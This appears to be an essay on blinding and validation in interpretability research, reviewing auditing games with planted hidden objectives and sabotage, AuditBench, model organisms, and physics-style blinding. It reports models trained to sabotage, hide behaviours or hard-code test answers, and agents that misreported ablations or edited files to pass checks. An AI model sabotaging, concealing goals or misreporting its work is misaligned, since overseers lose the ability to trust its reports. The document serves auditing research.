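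The autoencoders had also been easier to use because Anthropic's researchers trained them on data that included the made-up articles. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues partly addressed this in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* by using a public autoencoder that had not been trained on the articles. They planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download, and confirmed that the objective extended to mistakes left out of the later training. Among the 20 features most active on the assistant's marker, they found one that was active where the model exploited various mistakes. In the original Llama, however, that feature was active mostly on technical text, including chemistry, so an auditor might have passed over it. The researchers did not run an auditing game and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team.

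### Telling saboteurs from harmless models

In January 2026, Anthropic reported a blind audit that did include harmless models. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and compared them with two that had no such training. They did not train the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, which would have made the test harder.

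An automated auditor, itself a language model, tested all five models in simulated situations and produced about 2,100 transcripts from roughly 700 starting instructions. It scored each transcript and wrote a summary report on each model. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to read the reports and any transcripts he chose. He sorted all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models.

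Random guessing would sort all five models correctly only once in 32 attempts, or once in ten if the auditor knew that three were saboteurs. The result is weaker evidence about false alarms, because only two models were harmless, and an auditor who wrongly judged 30% of harmless models to be saboteurs would still clear both about half the time. Bowman did find reasons to suspect the two harmless models. One had given a plainly false report while monitoring other AI systems, but he found no further clear examples of sabotage.

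The automated auditor alone caught only one of the three sabotaging models. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always identified the sabotage, but the overall summaries omitted it for the other two, whose average scores were no worse than those of the two harmless models. All five models misbehaved in minor, erratic ways, and a few serious incidents did not stand out in the averages. Bowman found these incidents by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

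The choice of harmless models affected this result. All five came from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extra training on internal company knowledge, and they behaved worse than the public version. Treutlein and colleagues report that the automated auditor would have caught every saboteur if they had compared the saboteurs' scores with those of the public version. That test would have been unfair, because the scores would also have separated the harmless models from the public one. A good blank should match the planted cases in everything except the planted property.

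This audit tested whether people and programs can recognise bad behaviour in what a model writes and does, but not whether anyone could find the cause by reading the network's internals.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

A game with human teams is expensive, and the players cannot repeat it once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the players with an investigating agent, a language model that can use tools and starts each investigation with no memory of earlier ones. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. One model flattered every user, another quietly favoured Russia's interests, and another gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic.

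The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The 14 behaviours, two ways of planting and two kinds of secrecy training gave 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 tool configurations, or 11,648 investigations in all. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and succeeded if another language model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour.

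| What the agent could use besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The model continues plain text, from many openings written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages, with a helper model varying the setting | 53.2% |
| The model finishes replies begun by a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
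| Reports from an automated behavioural auditor | 30.9% |
| Replies from the model after researchers push its activations towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools needs access to the network's internals. Five of the other tools do, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On models trained on documents and given the weaker secrecy training, these five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and given the same secrecy training. With the stronger secrecy training, they lowered the success rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points.

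Sheshadri and colleagues do describe a case where a sparse autoencoder helped. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts when it could only converse with the model. It succeeded in 8 attempts with the autoencoder, which showed active features for AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, and in 15 with two of the techniques that used a helper model. But the model was one of 12 that the researchers had set aside for developing their tools, so the result is weak evidence of how the autoencoder would do on an unfamiliar model.

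Allowing ten guesses could also inflate the success rates, because an agent trained on text about AI safety could guess flattery or excessive agreement without querying the model. Sheshadri and colleagues could measure this by having an agent make its ten guesses without access to the model, much as Chen measured how well a rule could score without using the explanation. The comparison between tools is more reliable than the absolute rates, since the agent gets ten guesses with every tool. AuditBench's main comparison also includes no blanks.

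### Why good evidence often failed to help

While developing the AuditBench tools, Sheshadri and colleagues tested them without the agent. They gave a tool's output to a language model that knew the planted behaviour and asked it whether the output contained enough information to identify that behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's success rate, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

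One reason was that the agent underused good tools. It never tried plain text continuation in two thirds of the investigations where it was available. Some behaviours showed up reliably when a helper model supplied many openings, but the agent found them only about 15% of the time when it had to write the openings itself.

Other tools distracted the agent. Models pushed towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. When it had the automated auditor's reports, it questioned the model about a third as often as without them. It found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts by conversation alone, but in only 37 with the reports. The reports did help with some behaviours, including a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, which the agent found in 41 attempts with the reports and 17 without.

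The agent also failed to work out what the evidence meant. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, a strong clue to anyone who knows about the cheating. The agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code.

A judge who knows the answer will recognise such a clue at once, but an auditor has to pick it out of many irrelevant features and think of the right explanation. The unblinded follow-up to the Marks game has the same weakness. Testing a tool with a judge who knows the answer can show that the evidence is present, which helps improve the tool, but it usually overstates how much the tool would help someone who doesn't know the answer.

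### Networks whose workings are known

In an auditing game, the organisers plant a behaviour in a network but still do not know exactly how the network produces it. Testing a claim about a circuit requires a network whose circuit somebody already knows. A tool called Tracr can produce such a network by compiling a short program into one. The compiled network carries out the program's steps in known places, but its weights look quite unlike those of a trained network.

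Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made more realistic networks by training them to follow a known design. Suppose a program adds two numbers and then doubles the sum. Given 2 and 3, it returns 10. If someone replaces the sum with the 9 it would have calculated for 4 and 5, it returns 18. The researchers trained each network so that swapping the activations of the matching component changed the network's output in the same way, and so that components outside the intended circuit did not affect the output. They used these networks to compare methods of finding circuits, and they could also train a network with a known circuit for the kind of sentence about Mary and John that Mahale studied.

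Mahale found thousands of circuits with no way to tell which was right, whereas in these networks the correct circuit is known. But the researchers also trained these networks to have a clean boundary between the circuit and everything else. A method that assumes such a boundary may work well on them but badly on an ordinary language model, where several components may share a task or compensate for one another.

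Researchers have run similar tests by planting triggers in image classifiers. For example, they train a classifier to give the wrong label whenever a small patch appears in the picture, then check whether a tool reveals the patch. They know the trigger but not the circuit that responds to it.

*Pando* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. Each model receives ten named facts, such as the details of a car for sale, and answers yes or no. The researchers train it to follow a hidden decision tree, which might check the price first and then the mileage. An investigating agent sees some of the model's decisions, with or without a tool's output, and tries to predict new ones. Because the researchers know which facts the tree uses, they can tell whether a tool picks out the facts that determine the answer or just any facts in the prompt. They argue that a method that fails in such a simple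 setting is unlikely to succeed on real models.

### Do planted properties resemble natural ones?

That argument assumes that planting a property makes it easier to find, and there is good evidence that it often does. Most researchers plant properties by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on examples of one behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 such models. The researchers ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same text, which was unrelated to the fine-tuning, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and translated the difference into words. These words revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. The traces were far stronger than those left by ordinary training for conversation, and the researchers consider them artificially strong.

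The strength of the traces depends on how researchers plant the behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small models. The quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. The researchers used seven training methods, adjusted so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method. An agent that did not know the quirk then tried to identify it from an activation oracle's answers. It was right 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% when the researchers had worked the quirk into one stage of the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards. The average was 16.3% for models trained on the output of other models that already had a quirk.

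The ranking of the training methods also changed from one quirk to another and between two families of models. A tool that succeeds on models trained one way may therefore fail on models that behave identically but were trained differently. AuditBench also found that success varied with the training method. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the weaker secrecy training, and 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations with the stronger secrecy training.

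The way a property is planted can also favour a particular kind of tool. In AuditBench, asking the model to continue plain text worked best on the models that had learned their behaviour from plain text, with success rates above 80%. In the Marks game, the made-up articles stated the hidden objective outright, which gave both keyword searches and autoencoders something to find. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that a natural objective might never be stated in the training data. LZ's physicists had a theory of what their signal would look like, so they could make their false events match it, but nobody has a comparable theory of what a naturally acquired objective looks like inside a network.

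Planting a property sometimes makes it harder to find, because careless fine-tuning damages the model. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that fine-tuned test models typically contradict themselves when asked about the same subject repeatedly, while leading commercial models rarely do. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the Pando models. The quality of their conversation was 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning was easy to tell from the original's. The researchers then retrained the models with the same decision trees but a gentler method. The logit lens, a tool that translates activations into words, improved most on the models that had recovered the most general ability.

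This weakens Pando's argument that failure in a simple setting predicts failure in a hard one, because the damage may cause part of the failure. The evidence is correlational, and the correlation is not always in the same direction. When Wang, Bau and Wallace planted biases in models that answered medical questions, the models that kept more of their original ability revealed more about a planted racial bias, but the models that kept more of their conversational quality revealed less about a planted gender bias.

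Researchers also disagree about whether mixing in unrelated training data is a good remedy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* recommends mixing in as much as possible to weaken the traces. Szablewski and colleagues used activation oracles to compare mixed and unmixed training in eight cases. Mixing made the quirk harder to find in two cases, made it easier to find in two, and made little difference in four. Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against adding general conversations to the training data, because doing so made the models' written reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. Until researchers settle this, testing a tool on models whose properties were planted in many different ways is safer than relying on one method.

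The most direct check is to try the tools on behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched models' answers to real users for surprising mistakes and habits. In one case, Gemma misread a short piece of code that picks a random number, evidently because the names "max" and "min" in the code were misleading. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

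They turned such experiments into a test. An agent reads the conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimates the probability that the change would substantially alter the behaviour. The correct answer comes from running the model on the changed prompt, so it does not depend on anyone's opinion of an explanation. Some agents could also consult an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a third tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. All three had helped in earlier auditing games, but here none of them made the agent's predictions better than reading the conversation alone, for any of the two audited models and three families of agent. All four researchers had helped to develop activation oracles, so they had reason to hope for a different result.

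Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is because a planted quirk often appears in the activations as a concept that doesn't belong there, such as a secret word that occurs nowhere in the conversation. An auditor can find it by looking for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural mistake is usually something already in the prompt, like the name "max". The tools generally detected both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The tool that writes sentences stated such a connection for only 0.6% of the changes that actually altered the behaviour.

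The test differs from an auditing game in its task as well as in using behaviour that nobody planted. An auditor in a game has to discover an unknown behaviour, whereas the agent in this test already knows the behaviour and has to judge a proposed cause, which may be a harder use of the same tools. The agent also was not allowed to alter the model's activations, because that would come close to running the experiment. Giving agents the same prediction task on models with planted quirks would help to show whether the tools failed because the behaviour was natural or because the task was different.

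## How can researchers be blinded when they design both the hypothesis and the test data?

A person who plants a property in a model knows the answer and can hide it from the auditors. Nobody knows the answer for a natural feature, but a researcher can still hide other things from herself, such as the test prompts, the scores so far, or which component was switched off when the model wrote a given text. She usually has all of this information, so to be blind to any of it, she has to hand it to a custodian before it can influence her.

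For the legal feature, the main practices from physics and medicine would look like this:

| Practice | What to hide | Who would hold it | What weakens the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden signal region | The test prompts where the effect should appear, and the feature's activity on them | A colleague, or a server that releases the scores once | Anyone with the model can write similar prompts and score them, and there is rarely a background estimate |
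| Hidden offset and sign | The size and direction of an ablation's effect on a numerical score | A program that disguises every score it displays | The researcher can rerun the ablation without the disguise, or see the effect in the model's text |
| Secret injection | Which models contain a planted property and which are blanks | The people who planted it | Planting changes the model, and planted properties may be easier to find than natural ones |
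| Allocation concealment | Whether the next prompt will go to the ablation or to a control | A program with a random list | A new list costs nothing, so a researcher can discard an unlucky draw |
| Blinded assessment | Which component was off when the model wrote a text | A custodian who replaces the labels with codes | Damaged text may give the ablation away, and a feature's top passages suggest its expected name |

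Allocation concealment is in one way easier in interpretability research than in medicine. Patients join a trial one at a time, so a doctor can try to guess the next assignment and steer patients accordingly. A researcher can fix every prompt before the program draws the list of assignments, so no one can steer prompts into a particular group.

The hidden offset would be most useful while the researcher is still fixing her code, because she could see that a fix changes the result without learning whether the true effect is large. It would not help her decide what a feature means, because that judgement is not a number that can be offset.

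### Cheap prompts and open weights

A sponsor can repeat a drug trial until it gives the desired result, and Klein and Roodman note that medical journal editors responded by requiring researchers to register every trial before it begins. Repeating a test on a language model is far cheaper, so a researcher can keep writing new prompts until a meaningless feature passes by luck. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* mentions a dozen wordings and three model families as a reasonable range for one study, which makes 36 versions even if the scoring stays the same. Hiding the scores does not limit the number of attempts, so the custodian has to accept the prompts only once and log every run.

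The researcher also cannot put an open model out of her own reach, since its weights are on her computer. But some blinding in physics depended on honesty too. Klein and Roodman report that KTeV's physicists chose the seed for the random number generator that produced their offset, so they could presumably have reconstructed it. Experimenter's bias is usually unintentional, so blinding that someone would have to break on purpose still gives useful protection.

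In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) asked whether a model's activations help to predict its mistakes when a detector already has the model's visible output. The correct answers came from public catalogues and a published question set, so the researchers could have looked at them early, but they locked the samples, the features and the rules of interpretation before the formal analysis used the answers. They also published digital fingerprints of the protocol and the time of unblinding.

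Adding activations from the model Qwen raised detection accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 0.029, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their strictest test required the lower end of the gain's confidence interval to exceed 0.02. It was 0.0189, so they reported a failure. If they had set the threshold after seeing that number, they could easily have found a reason to prefer 0.015.

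A program meant to keep results hidden can fail if nobody checks what it reveals. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) describes a preregistered study of 60 training runs whose results were supposed to stay hidden until all had finished. The software scored each run as it ended, and the researchers saw results before they corrected an error in a denominator and reached their verdict. They report that no change to the protocol depended on the results, but they could no longer claim to have been blind.

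### Background, and reading examples one by one

When physicists search for a rare decay, they estimate how many events they would see without it. Interpretability researchers seldom make the equivalent estimate of how often a comparable but irrelevant component would produce the same effect. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that claimed to have found the circuit a model uses to recognise questions it cannot answer. The effect of removing this circuit would have looked like evidence by itself, but the agent's own check showed that it was only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components.

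Naming a component from examples is harder to blind, and the name may not describe what the component does on other text. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked an attention head, a component that draws information from earlier tokens. An earlier paper had called it a "previous-token head". On 150 passages of general text, the head gave the most attention to the previous token only 42% of the time.

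When researchers design both the hypothesis and the test data, the custodian can have raters pick out the new passages that fit a feature's proposed name. Some passages should come from an unrelated feature, so that the raters cannot assume the name is right. A hidden offset cannot help in this situation.

### Dividing the work

The muon experiment at Brookhaven, the predecessor of Fermilab's, divided its analysis so that no group could calculate the answer alone. According to Klein and Roodman, one group measured how fast the muons' spin rotated and another measured the magnetic field. Each group added its own hidden offset to its result, and the collaboration combined the two numbers only when both were final.

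An interpretability study has five jobs to divide. The proposer chooses the feature, states what should happen when it is off, and defines what counts as legal text. The prompt writer receives the definition but not the feature's top passages, so has no reason to favor words like "whereas". The custodian runs the model, checks that the ablation set the feature to zero, and replaces the labels with codes. The rater reads each text and answers a fixed question about it. The analyst writes the calculation and the rules for excluding texts while the conditions are still called A and B.

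Fewer than five people can do this. A program can do most of the custodian's work, and the prompt writer can also be the rater if they know neither the hypothesis nor the assignments. The proposer can write the calculation if someone else holds the codes, but should not write the prompts or rate the texts, because the proposer's expectations would bias those tasks most.

A team should also write its rule for judging the hypothesis before it has any results, because bias can change the conclusion even when it changes the estimates only slightly. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told two AI agents to look for the defensible analysis that best fitted a hypothesis. Over 20 runs, the share of significantly negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, with fully overlapping confidence intervals in both cases. But the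 instruction reversed the first agent's usual verdict on the hypothesis, and in one run that agent loosened its own threshold to accept a p-value of 0.10.

Analysts should not know which result the proposer hopes for. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave AI agents different personas to study the influence of prior beliefs, and the agents explored different analyses of the same data.

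### AI agents as blinded workers

Unlike a colleague who works nearby, an AI agent can start work with no memory of the project. When Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) had agents analyse old collider data in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, they started every agent as a new process and gave it only the files for its own task. One reviewer saw the physics question and the draft, but not the team's methods handbook or any earlier review.

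Bai and colleagues applied the idea to interpretability research. They collected 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people, and built a system called MechEvalAgent to check them by running their code. For the replication test, the same language model that had done the research repeated the experiments in a new session, without the final report, and another agent compared the results. In one project, the rerun gave a correlation of 0.72 instead of the reported 0.66, because the original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention. *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025), an earlier account of the system, describes a research agent that claimed to have run ablations when its code had not.

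The system found 67 of the 87 failures that human reviewers found, plus 51 that they had missed. Those 51 may not all be real, because the system ran three times and recorded a failure if any run reported one, and some disagreements were about how to read the checklist. Three of the paper's authors did the human review, with one reviewer for each project. The specific errors are more convincing than the totals, because anyone can confirm them by reading the code.

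Withholding the report did not make the agent fully blind. It still had the research plan, which stated the hypothesis, so it knew what the original researchers had hoped to find. A list of files can also reveal the result. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tried to have an AI reviewer check a result without knowing what it was. The prompt left out every figure and every earlier verdict, but it listed two files that stated the figures. The reviewer raised six substantive problems that six earlier reviews had not. Dong draws no conclusion about blinding from this, because the reviewer could have read the figures in those files, and a seventh ordinary review might also have found new problems.

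What a model learned in training is the hardest leak to close. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the components of known circuits. At each step it proposed three to five hypotheses and could write new prompts to test them, so, like a human researcher, it designed both the hypotheses and the test data. When they asked Claude directly, it could list the components of the well-known circuit for sentences about Mary and John, along with their published functions. It had not mentioned this knowledge while working on the task. GPT-5, which judged the explanations, also showed signs of knowing the circuit, so using models from two companies did not solve the problem.

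Claude's accuracy fell sharply when the researchers replaced more than about 70% of the experimental evidence with noise, so Claude was not relying on memory alone. At lower levels of noise, accuracy fell very little, which could mean either that Claude relied on memory or that it could still read the evidence.

Researchers can measure some of these leaks. *ReplicationBench* (2025) tests whether agents can reproduce results from astrophysics papers. It reports that agents asked to guess without running code got fewer than 9% of the answers from memory. When the papers still showed the key values, some agents scored at least 15 to 20% higher by copying them. An interpretability team could run the same guessing check by asking an agent to explain a circuit before giving it any evidence.

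Hiding familiar names may also help. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) presents a way to hide identities that a language model might recognise in data. A custodian could likewise renumber a network's components so that an agent could not recall what it had learned about "layer 9, head 9". The agent could still recognise a famous task from the prompts. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) instead uses partly artificial circuits with known answers, but these are smaller and more orderly than many circuits in ordinary language models.

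Removing an agent's access to data is a stronger form of blinding than telling it not to look. Moreno and colleagues instructed their agents not to look at the signal region, and the agents had to wait for a person's approval before analysing all the data. Bai and colleagues had forbidden their agents to edit the original files, but in early runs the agents sometimes did so anyway to justify a pass. The team then restricted access to the files and tracked every change. A custodian should likewise keep condition labels where the agent has no permission to read them.

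Agents, like human researchers, can be swayed by a result when deciding whether to revise an analysis after unblinding. In one of Moreno and colleagues' analyses, the first unblinded measurement of a Higgs boson signal was 0.34 ± 1.20, where standard theory predicts 1. The agent then replaced an arbitrary assumption about the main background with a direct measurement it had already made but not used, which changed the result to 1.20 ± 1.13. The change was sensible, and both results fit the theory because the uncertainties are so large. But nobody knows whether the agent would have looked for the problem if the first result had been 1.0. The team published both values so readers can judge the change.

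### A worked study of the legal feature

Suppose the proposer predicts that the model will tend to drop legal language when its legal feature is turned off, or ablated. An outside writer supplies the openings of 200 legal documents, some in traditional wording and some in plain English. A program randomly picks 100 openings for which the legal feature will be ablated. For the other 100, a matched control feature is ablated instead. The control is about as active on these openings, and removing it harms the model's predictions about as much. The model continues each opening, and raters who don't know which feature was ablated decide whether the continuation has stopped being legal text.

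They find the predicted change in 62 of the 100 texts with the legal feature off and in 41 of the 100 controls:

difference = 0.62 − 0.41 = 0.21

standard error = √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.41 × 0.59 / 100) ≈ 0.069

95% interval = 0.21 ± 1.96 × 0.069 ≈ 0.075 to 0.345

The legal feature therefore appears to matter, but its effect could be anywhere from 7.5 to 34.5 percentage points. Without the control, the researcher would have reported a change in 62% of texts, although removing a comparable feature changes about two thirds as many. The calculation treats the 200 openings as independent, so the interval would be too narrow if the writer had based them on a few templates.

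After rating each text, the raters guess which feature was off. For the 100 texts with the legal feature off, they are right 55 times, wrong 25 times and answer "don't know" 20 times. The blinding index used in clinical trials is (55 − 25) / 100 = 0.30, with a 95% interval of about 0.13 to 0.47. The interval excludes zero, so luck is an unlikely explanation for their correct guesses outnumbering their wrong ones.

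This does not prove that the labels leaked. If the raters knew the hypothesis, or had worked it out, they might guess "legal feature" whenever they saw the predicted change and "control" whenever they did not. They would then have been right 62 times and wrong 38 times, for an index of 0.24, well within the interval. A real effect can therefore produce an index of this size without a leak, as an effective drug can in a trial. The raters might also prefer to guess "legal feature", in which case the index for the control texts would be negative. If the index were clearly positive in both groups and well above what the effect could explain, the analyst should look for a clue, such as repeated words that appear only when the legal feature is off.

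The analyst can also calculate how much bias would change the conclusion. If the raters had wrongly seen the predicted change in eight of the texts with the legal feature off, the true count would be 54, and the interval would run from slightly below zero to 0.27. With an index of 0.30, the team can't rule out eight such errors, so it should describe the result as promising and repeat the rating with new raters and better disguised texts.

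Ordinary checks on raters can miss a failure of blinding. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) reports three blind evaluations with 1,885 pairs of outputs from generative models. The researchers registered checks for whether the rater's choices drifted over time, favoured one side of the screen or changed when a pair was repeated, and found none of these problems. Such checks catch a careless rater, but a rater who recognised one model's style and consistently preferred it would pass them all.

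The invented result also does not distinguish law from formality. To separate the two, the analyst can look at the plain-English documents alone. If these documents made up half of each group and showed the same rates as the full set, the interval would widen to about 0.02 to 0.40. The writer should therefore supply more of them if the proposer's claim is about law.

Testing a model has an advantage over most trials because the same prompt can receive both treatments. If the custodian ran all 200 openings under both conditions and the rates stayed the same, the interval would narrow to about 0.11 to 0.31, but this would require twice as many ratings. No rater should see both versions of an opening, since comparing them could reveal which feature was off.

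### What one person can do, and what takes a team

A lone researcher can do much of this with a short script. She can take passages from a public collection of legal documents by a fixed rule instead of writing them. The script can assign the conditions, add some texts from the unaltered model as blanks, shuffle everything and store the codes in a file that she opens only after rating. She can save a dated plan and a log of every run. Rating the 200 texts at one a minute takes a little over three hours. She still knows the hypothesis and may recognise the ablation, but she can no longer score a text generously just because it is labelled as having the legal feature off.

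An AI agent in a new session could write the prompts from her definition at almost no cost. But it may share her stereotype of legal prose, so real documents are a better source when they exist.

Effort may be a bigger obstacle to blinding than any problem of principle. *Epistemic Blinding* identifies operational overhead as the main barrier to its own method, based on judgement rather than measurement, and its software therefore runs as an add-on to a coding agent. Bai and colleagues' human reviewers needed an average of 2.2 hours to check a project, and often more than 3.35 hours when people had written it. The agents typically took less than 30 minutes for AI-generated projects and about an hour for the others. Automated checking is therefore fast enough for most papers, although someone still has to decide which of the problems it flags are real.

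Even test cases that are meant to be free of errors need such a reading. Dong had an AI auditor examine 74 small scientific reports of this kind. It flagged 12, and 8 of those did contain unintended mistakes.

Other safeguards need more people. Secret injection requires one group to train the models and another to investigate them. Raters who don't know the hypothesis must come from outside the project, and someone must maintain a private set of prompts for years. This extra effort makes sense for a claim that others will rely on, such as that a monitor can detect deception, but not for every feature in a catalogue.

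A shared service could spread the work of blinding. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public platform where researchers would keep reviewing published work and turn good practice into guidelines. The platform could also hold sealed prompts and condition codes, although the paper's summary of the proposal does not include this. The paper cites two studies that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found both partly correct, but the first two had used methods too different to compare. An agreed protocol might have made their results comparable, but blinding either team would not have.

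### When to leave the work open

Researchers should explore without blinding until they have a prediction that could fail, because hiding results before then would slow them down without protecting any claim. A researcher looking for a legal feature needs to read the passages that activate it, try odd prompts and follow surprises. A team that doesn't look can miss a large signal, as the physicists who overlooked a large pion signal did. The researcher should also debug her ablation without blinding, on a feature whose effect she already knows.

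Unblinded exploration is easier to trust when researchers keep a record of it. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, let AI agents search freely for better ways to combine economic forecasts, logged the search, and tested the results on data held back until the search had ended. An interpretability researcher with 1,000 legal passages can likewise explore 200 of them, log what she tries, and seal the other 800 for the test.

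She can also hide only the final result. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), on machine learning in physics, recommends this while researchers repeatedly look for faults in their model and fix them. For the legal feature, she could inspect the prompts, the activations and the damage to ordinary text while a program withheld the comparison between the feature and its control.

The team should also record surprises during a blind test. If a rater notices that some continuations have lost their numbered clauses, the team should finish the planned test before exploring the idea openly. The feature may track the layout of legal documents instead of their content. That would be a new hypothesis, and testing it would require new prompts.
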